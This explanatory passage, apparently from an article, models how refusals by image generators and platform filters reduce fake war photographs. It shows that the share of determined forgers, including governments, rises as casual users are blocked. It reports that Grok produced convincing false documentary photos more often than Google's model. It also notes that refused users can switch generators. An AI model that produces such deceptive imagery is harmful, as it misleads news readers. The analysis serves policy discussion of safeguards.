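Controls on image generators can reduce the number of fakes without stopping the most determined forgers. Suppose 1,000 people each try to spread one false war picture. Of these, 900 are casual users and 100 are determined forgers who evade every control. If platforms stop half of the casual users, 550 fakes get through. If image generators first refuse half of the casual users, platforms face 450 casual fakes instead of 900 and stop half of those, so 325 fakes get through. Fact-checkers would have more time for each one. But the determined forgers' share would rise from 18 to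 31 per cent. In a war, those forgers include governments, whose pictures newspapers are more likely to print.

The gain would also be smaller if casual users moved to another generator. In Ye and colleagues' test, Grok produced convincing false documentary photographs about four times as often as Google's model, so someone whom Google refuses can try Grok instead. Central banks avoided this problem with copiers by persuading most large manufacturers to fit banknote detectors. X and xAI tightened Grok's filters only after a public scandal, when regulators were already investigating.
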